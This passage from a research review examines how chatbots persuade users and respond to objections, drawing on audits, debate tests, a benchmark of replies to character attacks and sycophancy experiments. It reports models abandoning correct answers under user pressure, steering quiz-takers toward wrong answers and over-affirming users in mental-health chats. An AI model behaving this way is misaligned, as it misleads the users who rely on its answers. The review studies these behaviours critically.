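Poungpeth and colleagues' count is better evidence of what chatbots' replies contain than of any attempt to influence the user, so it does not show that chatbots try to change people's minds in practically every message. One of the examples the researchers gave Gemini labels an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings as a logical appeal. By that standard, almost any competent explanation is persuasion, and logical appeal was most common (82.0%) in the forum for simple explanations. The researchers themselves caution that a message can contain a technique without being persuasive.

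Conversations about mental health were the exception, with encouragement in 53.1% of turns, compared with 19.6% overall. Chatbots also offered more compliments, affirmation and appeals to positive emotions in these conversations. The researchers consider this arguably appropriate, but worry that so much affirmation could confirm harmful beliefs or keep people from seeking professional help. The count can't show whether this happens, because the same label covers encouragement to see a doctor and encouragement to avoid one.

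The simulated user's style made much less difference than the topic. Chatbots gave more compliments in response to anecdotes and more evidence in response to factual questions, but logical appeal remained the most common technique in all 15 styles, including those in which users corrected the chatbot or questioned its logic. The chatbots may still have abandoned their positions in some of these replies, because conceding an objection and explaining why the user is right can count as a logical appeal, just as a rebuttal can.

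The five models favored different strategies. Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeal 9.2 percentage points more often than the five-model average, and evidence 8.0 points more often. GPT-5 relied more on framing. Qwen3 was the warmest, using appeals to positive emotion 11.1 points more often and affirmation 7.3 points more often. The researchers argue that these differences come from how each company trains its models. This is likely, since all five are broadly the same kind of language model, but the study did not test it by varying any model's training.

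When told to persuade, the chatbots used their two most common techniques even more. They used less reflective thinking, which means prompting users to examine their own situation, such as by asking a smoker what has made them think about quitting now. Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that the chatbots became more assertive and led users towards a conclusion. The instruction itself may explain this, because it gave each chatbot the goal of convincing users that its answer was correct. It also called the chatbot an expert in simplifying complex information, which alone could have produced more step-by-step explanation.

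The researchers say that spontaneous persuasion differs greatly from what earlier studies found when they tried to make chatbots as persuasive as possible. Their own figures show a smaller difference, since logical appeal is the most common strategy and framing the second most common, with or without an instruction to persuade.

### What the Reddit comments can tell us

Only 63.4% of the Reddit comments contained any technique on the list. People appealed to negative emotions 10.3 percentage points more often than the chatbots did, and described their own or other non-experts' experience 7.8 points more often. They also occasionally made threats, which the chatbots never did.

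Some of these differences probably come from the comparison itself. In one case, people were commenting on a political post reporting demands that Jared Kushner, an adviser to President Trump, resign for "depravity" over COVID-19 testing. The chatbots were asked a much calmer question about whether Kushner had really abandoned a national testing plan for political advantage, so it's not surprising that the people sounded angrier. People could also leave a brief remark, while the chatbots had to answer a question and then keep the conversation going.

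The researchers chose the ten most upvoted comments under each post because they judged that readers had found them relevant and well put. But readers may also upvote jokes or comments they already agree with. The selected comments therefore reflect what a forum's readers like, and may poorly represent how people argue when they want to change someone's mind.

A better baseline for that purpose is ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". This measure is rough, and *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes posters who give up their view from those who only qualify it and those who acknowledge a good point without really changing their minds. But unlike an upvote, a delta records the reaction of the person the comment was meant to persuade.

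### "I understand your perspective"

Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, used ChangeMyView to study the social side of chatbots' arguments. They started from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action, which holds that people reach agreement by sharing knowledge, building trust and finding common ground, among other things. Monti, Aiello and colleagues (2022), in *The language of opinion change on social media*, had already turned part of this theory into a measurement. They used software that estimates how likely a text is to express each of nine "social dimensions", including knowledge, trust, support, similarity and conflict.

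Dönmez and Falenska gave posts on social and political topics to GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all from 2023, and added the sentence "You have one chance to change my view." They compared the models' replies with 7,254 human comments that had earned a delta. All the human comments were written before 2016, so no chatbot can have produced them.

Nearly every reply by a model scored as expressing trust, often because it opened with a phrase like "I understand your perspective". Trust was the second rarest dimension in the successful human comments. The label is slightly odd, because the researchers define trust as a willingness to rely on someone else's actions or judgment. A chatbot can say it understands a view without relying on the user or conceding anything, and can reject the whole view in the next sentence. In politeness theory, the phrase protects the user's positive face before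 a disagreement.

The models made less use of two strategies that were more common in successful human comments than in unsuccessful ones. Human comments that earned a delta had 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge than those that did not, and 58% higher odds of expressing similarity, such as a shared interest or outlook. The models' replies had 47% lower odds of conveying knowledge than the successful comments, and 39% lower odds of expressing similarity.

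This seems to conflict with the 2026 audit, in which chatbots gave more evidence than people, but the two studies made different comparisons. The audit compared newer models with comments that were popular but not necessarily persuasive, while Dönmez and Falenska compared older models with people who had changed someone's mind. The measures also differ, since a step-by-step explanation counts as a logical appeal even if it contains no facts new to the reader.

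In a further test, American crowdworkers read 100 posts, each with one human comment that had changed the poster's view and one reply by GPT-3.5. For 83% of the posts, most of the workers thought GPT-3.5's reply was more likely to change the poster's view. However, the workers were guessing how a stranger would react. The human comments may also have been at a disadvantage because some came from the middle of a longer exchange, whereas GPT-3.5 wrote a complete answer to the post.

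The acknowledgement phrases don't explain the crowdworkers' preference. Dönmez and Falenska chose the pairs so that some human comments also expressed trust and others conveyed knowledge. The preference for GPT-3.5 was about the same in each combination. Length, tidiness or the quality of the argument could have mattered more.

Dönmez and Falenska nevertheless conclude that preference training tunes models to the way people communicate, and may make people easier to influence. They base this partly on how closely replies matched the posts they answered. On ChangeMyView, comments tended to succeed more when they matched the post in certain ways, such as conveying knowledge in reply to a post that did the same. GPT-3.5 matched support, knowledge and similarity more often than successful human comments did. Mistral, which the researchers class as an instruction model rather than a chat model,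 resembled people least in this respect.

Mistral and GPT-3.5 differ in much more than their preference training, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Mistral also expressed trust about as constantly as the other models, which makes it doubtful that chat training in particular produces phrases like "I understand your perspective". A direct test would compare the same model before and after preference training. Dönmez and Falenska also describe the matching replies as sycophantic, but these replies argued against the user's opinion, whereas sycophancy usually means siding with the user.

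### Complex sentences and moral words in 2024

Some studies count properties of words and sentences, which software can measure without judging a passage's purpose. Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, applied several such measures to arguments from an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. In that experiment, people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument for it by a person or by Claude 3 Opus. The human and machine arguments shifted opinion by similar amounts.

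Claude's arguments were harder to read than the human ones, with a school grade level of 13.3 compared with 12.2 on a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Their vocabulary was also more varied. Carrasco-Farré measured this with perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the entropy of the words in a text. It is equivalent to the number of different words the text would contain if it used each equally often. The average was 111 for Claude and 103 for people.

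Claude also used more moral language, averaging 12.1 moral terms per argument compared with 9.9 for people. Words such as "suffering", "dignity" and "protect" were more common in Claude's arguments, while people more often wrote "love", "country" and "racism". Claude and people hardly differed in how positive or negative their words were.

The evidence for the smaller differences is weaker than it looks. With 56 claims and four prompts, Claude would have written 224 arguments, but the study has 672 entries for them, exactly three times as many. Every word count that Carrasco-Farré reports is also a multiple of three. The analysis seems to have counted each argument three times, once for each reader. This would not change the averages, but it would make chance differences look more significant than they are. The main results are large enough to survive a correction, but some others, such as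 Claude's greater use of words about care, probably are not. Readability also depended on the prompt. When told to argue like an expert in rhetoric, Claude wrote text that was no harder to read than the human text.

Carrasco-Farré does not claim that complex sentences or moral words made Claude persuasive. These features could have helped, made no difference, or cancelled each other out. Evidence since 2024 has also complicated the premise that models and people are equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between the two, but results varied so much between studies that little can be inferred from the overall average about any particular model or task.

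### Whether the common techniques are the ones that persuade

A chatbot may use a technique often because it was instructed to, so even if persuasive chatbots mostly use logical appeals, those appeals may not be what persuades people. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections, and two language models then scored the conversations for 27 strategies. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the chatbots most often used politeness and evidence. Stafford points out in *Language models are persuasive* that this is not very surprising, because the researchers had prompted the chatbots to make a respectful case based on arguments. The researchers had also instructed them to begin by gently acknowledging the voter's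 views.

A technique that appears in nearly every conversation is hard to evaluate because few conversations lack it. This applies to the acknowledgement phrases in Dönmez and Falenska's study and to politeness in Lin's. The use of evidence varied more between conversations. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of a change in voters' attitudes. When Lin and colleagues told some chatbots not to use facts, those chatbots became less persuasive, but they also made fewer attempts to answer objections in advance.

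Lin and colleagues left the strategy "address objections" off their list because a chatbot can only answer the objections that a voter raises, and voters who raise many are probably harder to persuade. Answering objections would then correlate with failure to persuade, even if each answer helped a little.

A clear difference between how chatbots and people write does not necessarily explain why one is more persuasive. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people took a quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding tried in a chat to steer them to a right or wrong answer. Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude used fewer hedges than the humans and wrote about 70 words per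 question, while they wrote 14. But hedging did not predict whether participants followed the advice, and length no longer predicted it reliably once the analysis included other features of the language.

In this fuller analysis, extreme words such as "completely" and "totally" were the only feature that was both more common in Claude's messages and linked to success. They accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's advantage. This link is uncertain because no one randomly varied Claude's wording, and such words may accompany something else that persuades. DeepSeek v3 used them more than Claude did and was less persuasive overall.

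Another difficulty is that simulated users and human judges can favour different arguments. In *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2023) had one copy of Llama 2 argue about climate change with another that played a sceptic, and told the first which social dimension to use, such as trust or knowledge. Expressions of trust and support worked best, changing the sceptic's declared opinion in more than half of the conversations, while knowledge ranked fourth. Human judges who compared the arguments markedly preferred those based on knowledge.

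The simulated users in the 2026 audit had an easier task, since they only had to keep a conversation going and did not report whether they had changed their minds. They may still have differed from real users in what they asked and how stubbornly they argued. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* is based on 3,080 conversations with 770 real people, and attributes the persuasion that did occur to trust in AI and emotional appeals. In the audit's simulated conversations, by contrast, the chatbots appealed mostly to logic.

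## Tests of how chatbots reply to an objection

The simplest way to learn how a chatbot answers objections is to raise some and classify the replies. Mastrothanasis, Kladaki and Alexopoulos (2026) did this by hand in *Artificial Intelligence and Rhetorical Art*. To find out whether ChatGPT could act as a practice opponent for school rhetoric clubs, they debated with it themselves and changed their instructions until it kept to the form of a debate. They published the paper in February 2026 but used the version of ChatGPT from 24 May 2023, so some of the failures they found may no longer occur.

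### Getting ChatGPT to take turns

In the first attempt, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it wanted a debate and let it choose the topic. It chose the effect of artificial intelligence on work. Its 326-word response covered both sides, from higher productivity to lost jobs, so the researchers had no position to oppose.

For the second attempt, Mastrothanasis and colleagues set rules. Each side had to give a short counter-argument relevant to the other side's last one, or lose. ChatGPT agreed, chose to defend renewable energy, and again wrote at length. When the researchers complained, it apologised and offered a "concise counter-argument", which was still long and now defended fossil fuels. They write that ChatGPT did not argue for both positions this time, but their transcript shows it arguing for one and then the other. The rules may have caused this, because they required ChatGPT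 to counter the previous argument, and the only argument so far was its own.

The third attempt succeeded with a single rule: "Each must respond to the other by giving a short counter-argument." Small changes in wording still mattered. In a debate about a universal basic income, the researchers told ChatGPT to decide which side it wanted to support. It said it would argue in favour, but then wrote opening arguments for both sides. When they asked instead whether it would like "the affirmative or negative position", it took one side and waited.

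Newer models follow such instructions much better. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) told GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 to debate each other in turns of exactly five sentences, or four for closing speeches. In English, 95.6% of the turns had the required number of sentences. Researchers still write rules to make debaters engage with each other. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), debaters lose marks for making new arguments without engaging with their opponent's, and any argument they leave unanswered counts as conceded.

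### One debate, reply by reply

In the successful attempt, ChatGPT proposed the topic of capital punishment and argued that it deters crime. The researchers objected that fear of execution does not prevent crimes committed in the heat of the moment. ChatGPT addressed the objection by conceding the point about crimes of passion but maintaining that the death penalty deters planned crimes.

The researchers then repeated the objection in more words. ChatGPT conceded the point again, dropped deterrence, and argued that executions provide retribution and closure for victims' families. It could have replied that it had already accepted the objection and that nobody had refuted its argument about planned crimes.

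Next, the researchers objected that retribution is revenge, that punishment should correct criminals, and that a state that executes criminals commits the same crime they did. ChatGPT agreed that rehabilitation matters but wrote that the gravity of some crimes may warrant execution, which also permanently removes dangerous people from society. It did not respond to the charge of revenge or the comparison with murder. Each of its three replies had relied on a different reason. Although each began by acknowledging what the researchers had just said, the two sides were barely answering each other's arguments at this point.

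Finally, the researchers gave ChatGPT two nonsensical statements. To the claim that "when it's cold you need two mobile devices", it replied that two devices can be convenient but are not a necessity in cold weather, and recommended warm clothing and hand warmers. It answered the other, a remark about students' reading habits, just as seriously. All five of ChatGPT's replies in this debate begin with "While", followed by a concession and then a counterclaim, even though the nonsensical statements contained nothing to concede. Kim and colleagues instructed their labellers to mark paragraphs with this structure as concessions even when another move dominates.

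Mastrothanasis and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT produced counter-arguments without judging whether an objection was relevant or logical. But under their rule, ChatGPT had to give a counter-argument every time and could not reject an objection as off topic, which could also explain the result. When they later asked about the remark on mobile devices, ChatGPT did say it was unrelated to capital punishment.

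They asked this after making ChatGPT the judge of its own debate. It refused twice, saying that such judgments are subjective, but agreed when they told it to pretend to be a rhetoric contest judge who had just followed the debate. It gave a "slight edge" to the researchers, and its summary left out the nonsense. The researchers consider the omission a sign of discernment, but the nonsense came from the winning side, and a human judge might well have deducted marks for it. When the researchers suggested this, ChatGPT told them they were "absolutely right" and kept its verdict. It also credited them with emphasizing justice, which had been its own argument. In other runs it declared itself the winner, and without an independent judge we cannot tell which verdicts were sound.

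These debates show what ChatGPT could do in 2023, but not how often it did so. The researchers held only a few debates, acted as both opponents and judges, and changed their prompts along the way.

### Replies to 97 character attacks

Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, ran a larger test on one kind of objection, an attack on the speaker's character. They collected 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate made such an attack and the other replied. They gave these attacks to five language models and sorted the candidates' and models' replies into three categories.

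In an example adapted from theirs, Donald Trump says that Hillary Clinton lacks the stamina to be president. She could give a rebuttal by citing her official travels. She could use an undercutter by arguing that a president doesn't need unusual stamina to do the job well. Or she could use a character counterattack by calling Trump a corrupt liar.

Gajewska and colleagues use a formula to explain why a counterattack can be effective:

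Accept(A) = LogicalStatus(A) × Ethos(X)

In this theory of how counterattacks work, whether an audience accepts an argument depends on how well the argument stands up to criticism and on the speaker's credibility (*ethos*). Credibility is either 1 or 0, and at 0 the audience rejects whatever the speaker argues. For example, if Clinton ruins Trump's credibility, his remark about her stamina fails even though she has not answered it. The researchers did not measure whether counterattacks worked on any audience.

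In one condition, the prompt described the model only as a debater. In the other, it gave the model the persona of the candidate under attack, with background from Wikipedia. The table gives two figures for each model, the first without a persona and the second with one.

| Who replied | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Character counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
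| Gemini 2.5 | 61%, 75% | 27%, 7% | 12%, 18% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 57%, 64% | 19%, 10% | 24%, 26% |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 70%, 91% | 27%, 7% | 3%, 2% |
| GPT 5.1 | 75%, 77% | 12%, 9% | 13%, 13% |
| Grok 4.1 reasoning | 72%, 71% | 5%, 4% | 23%, 25% |
| Average of the models | 67%, 76% | 18%, 7% | 15%, 17% |

Without a persona, the models counterattacked about half as often on average as the candidates, who did so in 32% of their replies. GPT 4.1 mini almost never counterattacked, while Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok did so in nearly a quarter of their replies. These two models may not differ from the candidates at all, because the candidates' rate is based on only 97 replies and has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

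Gajewska and colleagues write that a persona moved the models towards human behaviour. It did so for undercutters, but the share of rebuttals moved further from the candidates' 59%, and the share of counterattacks hardly changed. The differences between the models' average and the candidates' shares of these three types of reply add up to 34 points both with and without a persona.

Undercutters were more common without a persona and rebuttals more common with one, and one of the exchanges suggests why. In 1984, Ronald Reagan, who was 73, joked that he would not exploit "my opponent's youth and inexperience". The opponent was Walter Mondale, a 56-year-old former vice president. Gemini 2.5, without a persona, replied, "What some call 'youth', I call fresh energy". This is in effect an undercutter, because it does not dispute the description. A chatbot playing Mondale could have rebutted the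 charge of inexperience by mentioning the vice presidency, but one without a persona has no career to cite, which could explain the difference.

### Why the models rarely counterattack

Gajewska and colleagues blame safety training, the part of preference training that discourages harmful replies. They think it has taught models to treat any criticism of a person's character as abuse. This is plausible, but they did not test it by giving the same attacks to a model before and after such training. It is also hard to reconcile with the abusive replies they quote. When Grok played Trump and was accused of embarrassing women, it mocked a former Miss Universe for gaining weight. If Grok's training allowed that reply, the training can hardly be why it avoided milder criticisms elsewhere.

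The prompt may also have mattered, because a model described only as a debater may follow the norms of formal debate, where personal attacks are usually out of place. The model may also have had little information about its opponent to use in a counterattack. Model size is another possible explanation, since GPT 4.1 mini, the smallest OpenAI model tested, had the lowest rate of counterattacks. Gajewska and colleagues note that the more advanced models counterattacked more.

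The human baseline of 32% also comes from politicians, so it is a poor estimate of how often people in general counterattack. A presidential candidate speaks to millions of voters and gains if they think less of the other candidate. Most people who argue with a chatbot have no audience, and a chatbot that insulted them would probably fail to persuade them and drive them away. The 32% is also an odd target because, by the rules of discussion that van Eemeren and Garssen teach, a speaker who answers an attack on their character with evidence is arguing better than one who returns the insult.

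The labels are another weakness. One human expert classified the replies alongside GPT 5.1 and Grok 4.1, which were also among the models being tested. Each model agreed with the expert moderately well (kappa of 0.62 and 0.63). A majority vote decided each label, subject to human oversight, so the two models could in principle outvote the expert on how to classify their own replies. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), a paper from a competition for debating systems, gives an example of language models misjudging a reply. A system that should have opposed a user argued the user's side instead. The human annotators failed its reply on all four of the competition's criteria, but six language models passed it on all four.

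The three categories also do not record concessions. ChatGPT's replies about the death penalty, which granted each objection before countering it, would have counted as rebuttals or undercutters. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how often models concede part of an attack, and models with a high share of rebuttals may still have conceded some points.

### What happens over several turns

The benchmark covers a single reply, but users often object again. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, report that models acting as persuaders mostly use "repetitive strategies", meaning the same few strategies for many different claims, and have little success. In their experiment, one model wrote a single message in favour of a false claim, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris (he worked in Munich). Another model read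 the message and answered a question about the claim. There was no second turn, so the experiment could not test whether a model keeps using a strategy after it has failed.

GPT-4o sorted the models' messages about 1,919 claims into 11 strategies. LLaMA 3.1 used well-structured reasoning in 71% of its messages. Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3 used flattery most often, in 26% and 29% of their messages respectively. Yet each model persuaded a copy of itself less often when told to use flattery than when given no strategy. Ju and colleagues then trained three of the models on pairs of successful and unsuccessful messages. Falcon's use of flattery fell to 18%, but LLaMA still used structured reasoning 67% of the time. Models evidently use some strategies more than others, largely regardless of the claim. It is not known whether they also keep to the same strategies after an objection, though in the death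 penalty debate ChatGPT changed its reason even when it did not need to.

Lai's debates do have later turns, eight in each. To measure repetition, Lai used software that represents the meaning of each claim as a list of numbers, and compared every claim with the most similar one from earlier in the same debate. Identical claims score 1. The English debates averaged 0.66, which fell only to 0.64 when the prompt asked each speaker for at least one new argument, example or other consideration. Chinese debates scored higher than English ones for all four models, but most of the gap disappeared when Lai translated the Chinese debates into English and rescored them.

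A high score does not prove that the models were repeating themselves. "Robots do not make residents lonelier" rebuts "Robots make residents lonelier", although the two sentences are very similar. Lai compared each claim with those of all the earlier speakers, so a debater who answers opponents directly may score higher than one who ignores them. When people labelled 200 pairs of claims for repetition, their labels correlated only weakly with the score (0.195, where 1 would be a perfect match). The pairs with the highest scores included both restatements and rebuttals.

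In *SAD*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe how strategies follow one another in 392,822 argumentative dialogues. People wrote these dialogues in ChangeMyView discussions between March 2016 and September 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Trained workers marked each comment for five strategies: statement, question, causal reasoning, example and analogy. In one dialogue, a user wants schools to stop teaching classic books and foster a love of reading instead. An opponent gives examples to show that schools can do both, and a supporter responds with counterexamples and a rhetorical question.

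Statements and questions were most prominent early in the dialogues. Causal reasoning and examples accumulated steadily through the middle, and late comments tended to combine several strategies. The most common transition was from one statement to another. Liu and colleagues interpret this pattern as an "argumentative pulse" that moves from simple claims to more complex ones. But the categories are little help in studying how people handle objections, because someone can use a statement to rebut an objection, concede it or ignore it.

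After studying the strategies that people used, Liu and colleagues asked models to write the next comment in a dialogue, with or without telling them which strategies to use. They did not let the models choose their own strategies over a whole conversation. Five debate-trained students rated replies by Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 as slightly more persuasive when the models were given the strategies. In a broader comparison judged by GPT-4.1, the strategies did not help every model. Claude 3 Haiku's replies became more persuasive and Qwen 3's less so, while GLM-4's got worse on all four of the qualities that GPT-4.1 rated.

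*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) compares people and models more directly. Signs of persuasion clustered in the middle turns of human dialogues, but in the last one or two turns of dialogues generated by language models. The task may explain this difference, since a model that writes both sides of a conversation can have the listener resist until the end.

Training can also change the order in which a model argues. The persuader in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) practised on simulated listeners and was rewarded based on the listeners' hidden beliefs during the conversation. It learned to find out what the listener thought before trying to change it. ChatGPT never did this in the death penalty debate, where asking the researchers what they meant by revenge might have led to a better reply than a new reason. However, real people may be less willing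 than simulated listeners to answer a chatbot's questions.

### The reply patterns and the evidence for them

Chatbots sometimes move towards the user's position. In an experiment reported in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o did so after a participant told a story about volunteering. The tests also support seven other patterns, which the table lists roughly from best to least supported.

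| Reply | Example | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | A candidate accused of lacking stamina cites official travels | Fairly strong for character attacks, where it was the most common reply for all five models; unknown for other objections |
| Character counterattack | Playing Mondale, Grok blames Reagan for the deaths of 241 Marines in Lebanon | Fairly strong that most models use it less than presidential candidates do; weak as to why |
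| Partial concession | ChatGPT grants that executions do not deter crimes of passion, but says they deter planned ones | Good that the pattern exists, since it also appears in ChatGPT's essays; nobody has counted it in these tests |
| Undercutter | "What some call 'youth', I call fresh energy" | Moderate that models use it; weak on how often, since the share ranged from 4% to 27% with the model and prompt |
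| Change of reason | ChatGPT moves from deterrence to retribution to public safety | Weak: one debate with a 2023 model |
| Arguing the other side | ChatGPT defends renewable energy, then fossil fuels | Weak: a few debates in 2023, where the wording of the prompt mattered, and one case from 2026 |
| Serious answer to an irrelevant objection | ChatGPT recommends hand warmers in a debate about the death penalty | Weak: two objections in one debate, under a rule that required a counter-argument |

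## Tests of whether chatbots keep their position when challenged

A chatbot that changes its answer when a user objects may be correcting a mistake or abandoning a correct answer. To tell the difference, researchers usually ask questions with known answers and record the model's answer before and after an objection. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each kind of change. In one, a model correctly answers that Brendan Canty is a musician, then switches to poet when the user asks "are you sure?" without giving a reason to change. In the other, a model attributes a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then switches to Bruch because it is given a reference note on Max Bruch's Violin Concerto No. 1.

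Many studies report only how often a model abandons correct answers. By that measure, a model that never changes its answer is perfect, although nobody can correct it. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, therefore reports two rates. The cave rate, k, is the share of correct answers that the model abandons, and the correction rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that it puts right. If the model first answers a proportion a of the questions correctly, then

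change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Challenging a chatbot's answers improves its accuracy only if it fixes more wrong answers than it abandons correct ones. Lee asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 1,000 questions with four options each and challenged every answer without giving a reason. The model was right 66% of the time at first. When allowed a full reply, it abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers and fixed 43.2% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. When Lee cut the replies off after 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), it fixed only 12.3% of its wrong answers and its accuracy did not rise. Random switching can't explain the 43.2%, because replacing every wrong answer with another option at random would fix only a third of them. But *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges without reasons overturned correct answers and did not fix wrong ones, so Lee's result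 may not hold for other models and questions.

### Why a model gives way

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preference training causes sycophancy, as is usually thought. It used three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. In one test, the models answered mathematical and medical questions and then faced rebuttals. They abandoned correct answers most often before they had any training as assistants, 59% to 78% of the time. After they had learned from example answers, they did so 51% to 61% of the time. Preference training then lowered the rate for two models and raised it slightly for the third.

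Agreement with users' opinions increased during training, but much of the increase came from the example answers. Preference training may still matter more in large commercial models, which learn from different data.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. They added false claims to multiple-choice questions and varied the source. Four models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 families followed a false claim more often when it came from an apparently reliable source, such as a lookup tool, than when it came from the user. Telling the models that only a private grader, and not the user, would see the answer made little difference. This is hard to explain if the models were adjusting their answers to please the reader. However, training that rewards agreement could also produce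 a habit of agreeing that persists when the user won't see the answer.

Models also give way because they can't check what the user says. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight current models 200 questions with their preliminary reasoning switched off. A scripted user then pushed a particular answer three times. The table leaves out conversations where the model endorsed that answer from the start.

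| What the user pushed | Share of final replies that endorsed it |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, which one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, which takes 4 to 16 clues to refute | 29.7% |
| An exact value for something unknowable | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy question | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

Among the harder puzzles, the models adopted the wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations about those they could not solve, but in 3.5% of conversations about those they could solve reliably. Most of these concessions therefore came when a model had no good answer to defend. When the researchers set reasoning to its maximum for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, both solved nearly all the harder puzzles and never adopted the wrong answer. The high figure for personal choices is harder to judge because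 those questions have no correct answer.

### The same argument from a user and before a judge

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether a counterargument succeeds more often when a user makes it. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, and give their reasoning. For each model, they selected questions that another model had answered differently. The first model was right in about half of these cases, and the other model was right in the rest. In one case, Llama 4 Maverick classified the sarcastic remark "Yeah, right" as an appeal to indignation, while DeepSeek V3 classified it as a "horse laugh", which means ridiculing an argument instead of answering it.

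In the conversational version, the user's next message contained the challenger's full reasoning. In the other version, the model acted as a judge and had to choose the more accurate of the two answers, which it received with the question in a single message. Kim and Khashabi measured how often the model ended up with the challenger's answer across all cases (F), and separately for cases in which its own answer had been right (F_c) or wrong (F_i). F_c corresponds to Lee's cave rate and F_i to the correction rate.

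| Model | All cases: user's reply | All cases: judge | Own answer right: user's reply | Own answer right: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 80.3% | 43.4% |
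| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% | 35.5% |

Seven of the eight models adopted the challenger's answer more often in conversation than as a judge, although the difference for DeepSeek V3 could be due to chance. The difference was largest for the Llama models. The eighth model, GPT-4o mini, changed its answer more often as a judge.

The user's message was neutral in tone and asked the model to "assess the following reasoning", so the effect does not depend on an insistent user. It may not depend on a user at all, because the challenge in the conversational version came after the model's answer, and the model may simply have given more weight to the latest message. Attributing that message to a third party would help to show whether it matters that the challenge comes from the user.

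Kim and Khashabi also varied the objection. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Objection | Adopted when own answer was right | Adopted when own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Reasoning with half the sentences removed | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Bare answer in a formal request | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
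| Short remark on where the two arguments diverge | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Formal objections with more reasoning were more persuasive to every model, even when the reasoning led to a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave each argument in 319 pairs a score out of 25. On average, successful rebuttals scored 0.89 points higher than the model's original reasoning, and unsuccessful ones scored 2.58 points lower. When the models gave in, they altered or dropped their original reasoning to fit the user's answer, and seldom apologised.

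Yet the most successful objection, "The answer should be C", contained no reasoning. Kim and Khashabi attribute its success to its casual, assertive style. It may also have succeeded partly because, unlike the formal requests, it didn't instruct the model to take its earlier analysis into account. A model could interpret it as a correction by someone who has the answer key.

Kim and Khashabi measure whether an objection improves accuracy by subtracting F_c from F_i, which gives 24.6 points for the judge and 17.1 for "The answer should be C". They call the judge's figure a net gain in accuracy, but the real gain is only about half as large because the models started out right in about half of the cases. In ordinary use, it would often be even smaller. By Lee's formula, "The answer should be C" lowers overall accuracy once a model is right more than 55% of the time, even if the user is always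 right when the model is wrong.

### Fallacious arguments

In *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues asked whether fallacious arguments persuade a model more than logical ones. Their benchmark, LOGICOM, dates from July and August 2023. GPT-3.5 tried to persuade either another copy of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 of 200 claims on controversial subjects, such as whether declawing cats should be legal. The other model was free to agree or disagree. In one version, the persuader argued as logically as it could. In another, a helper model rewrote its messages to include fallacies, such as personal attacks and false dilemmas.

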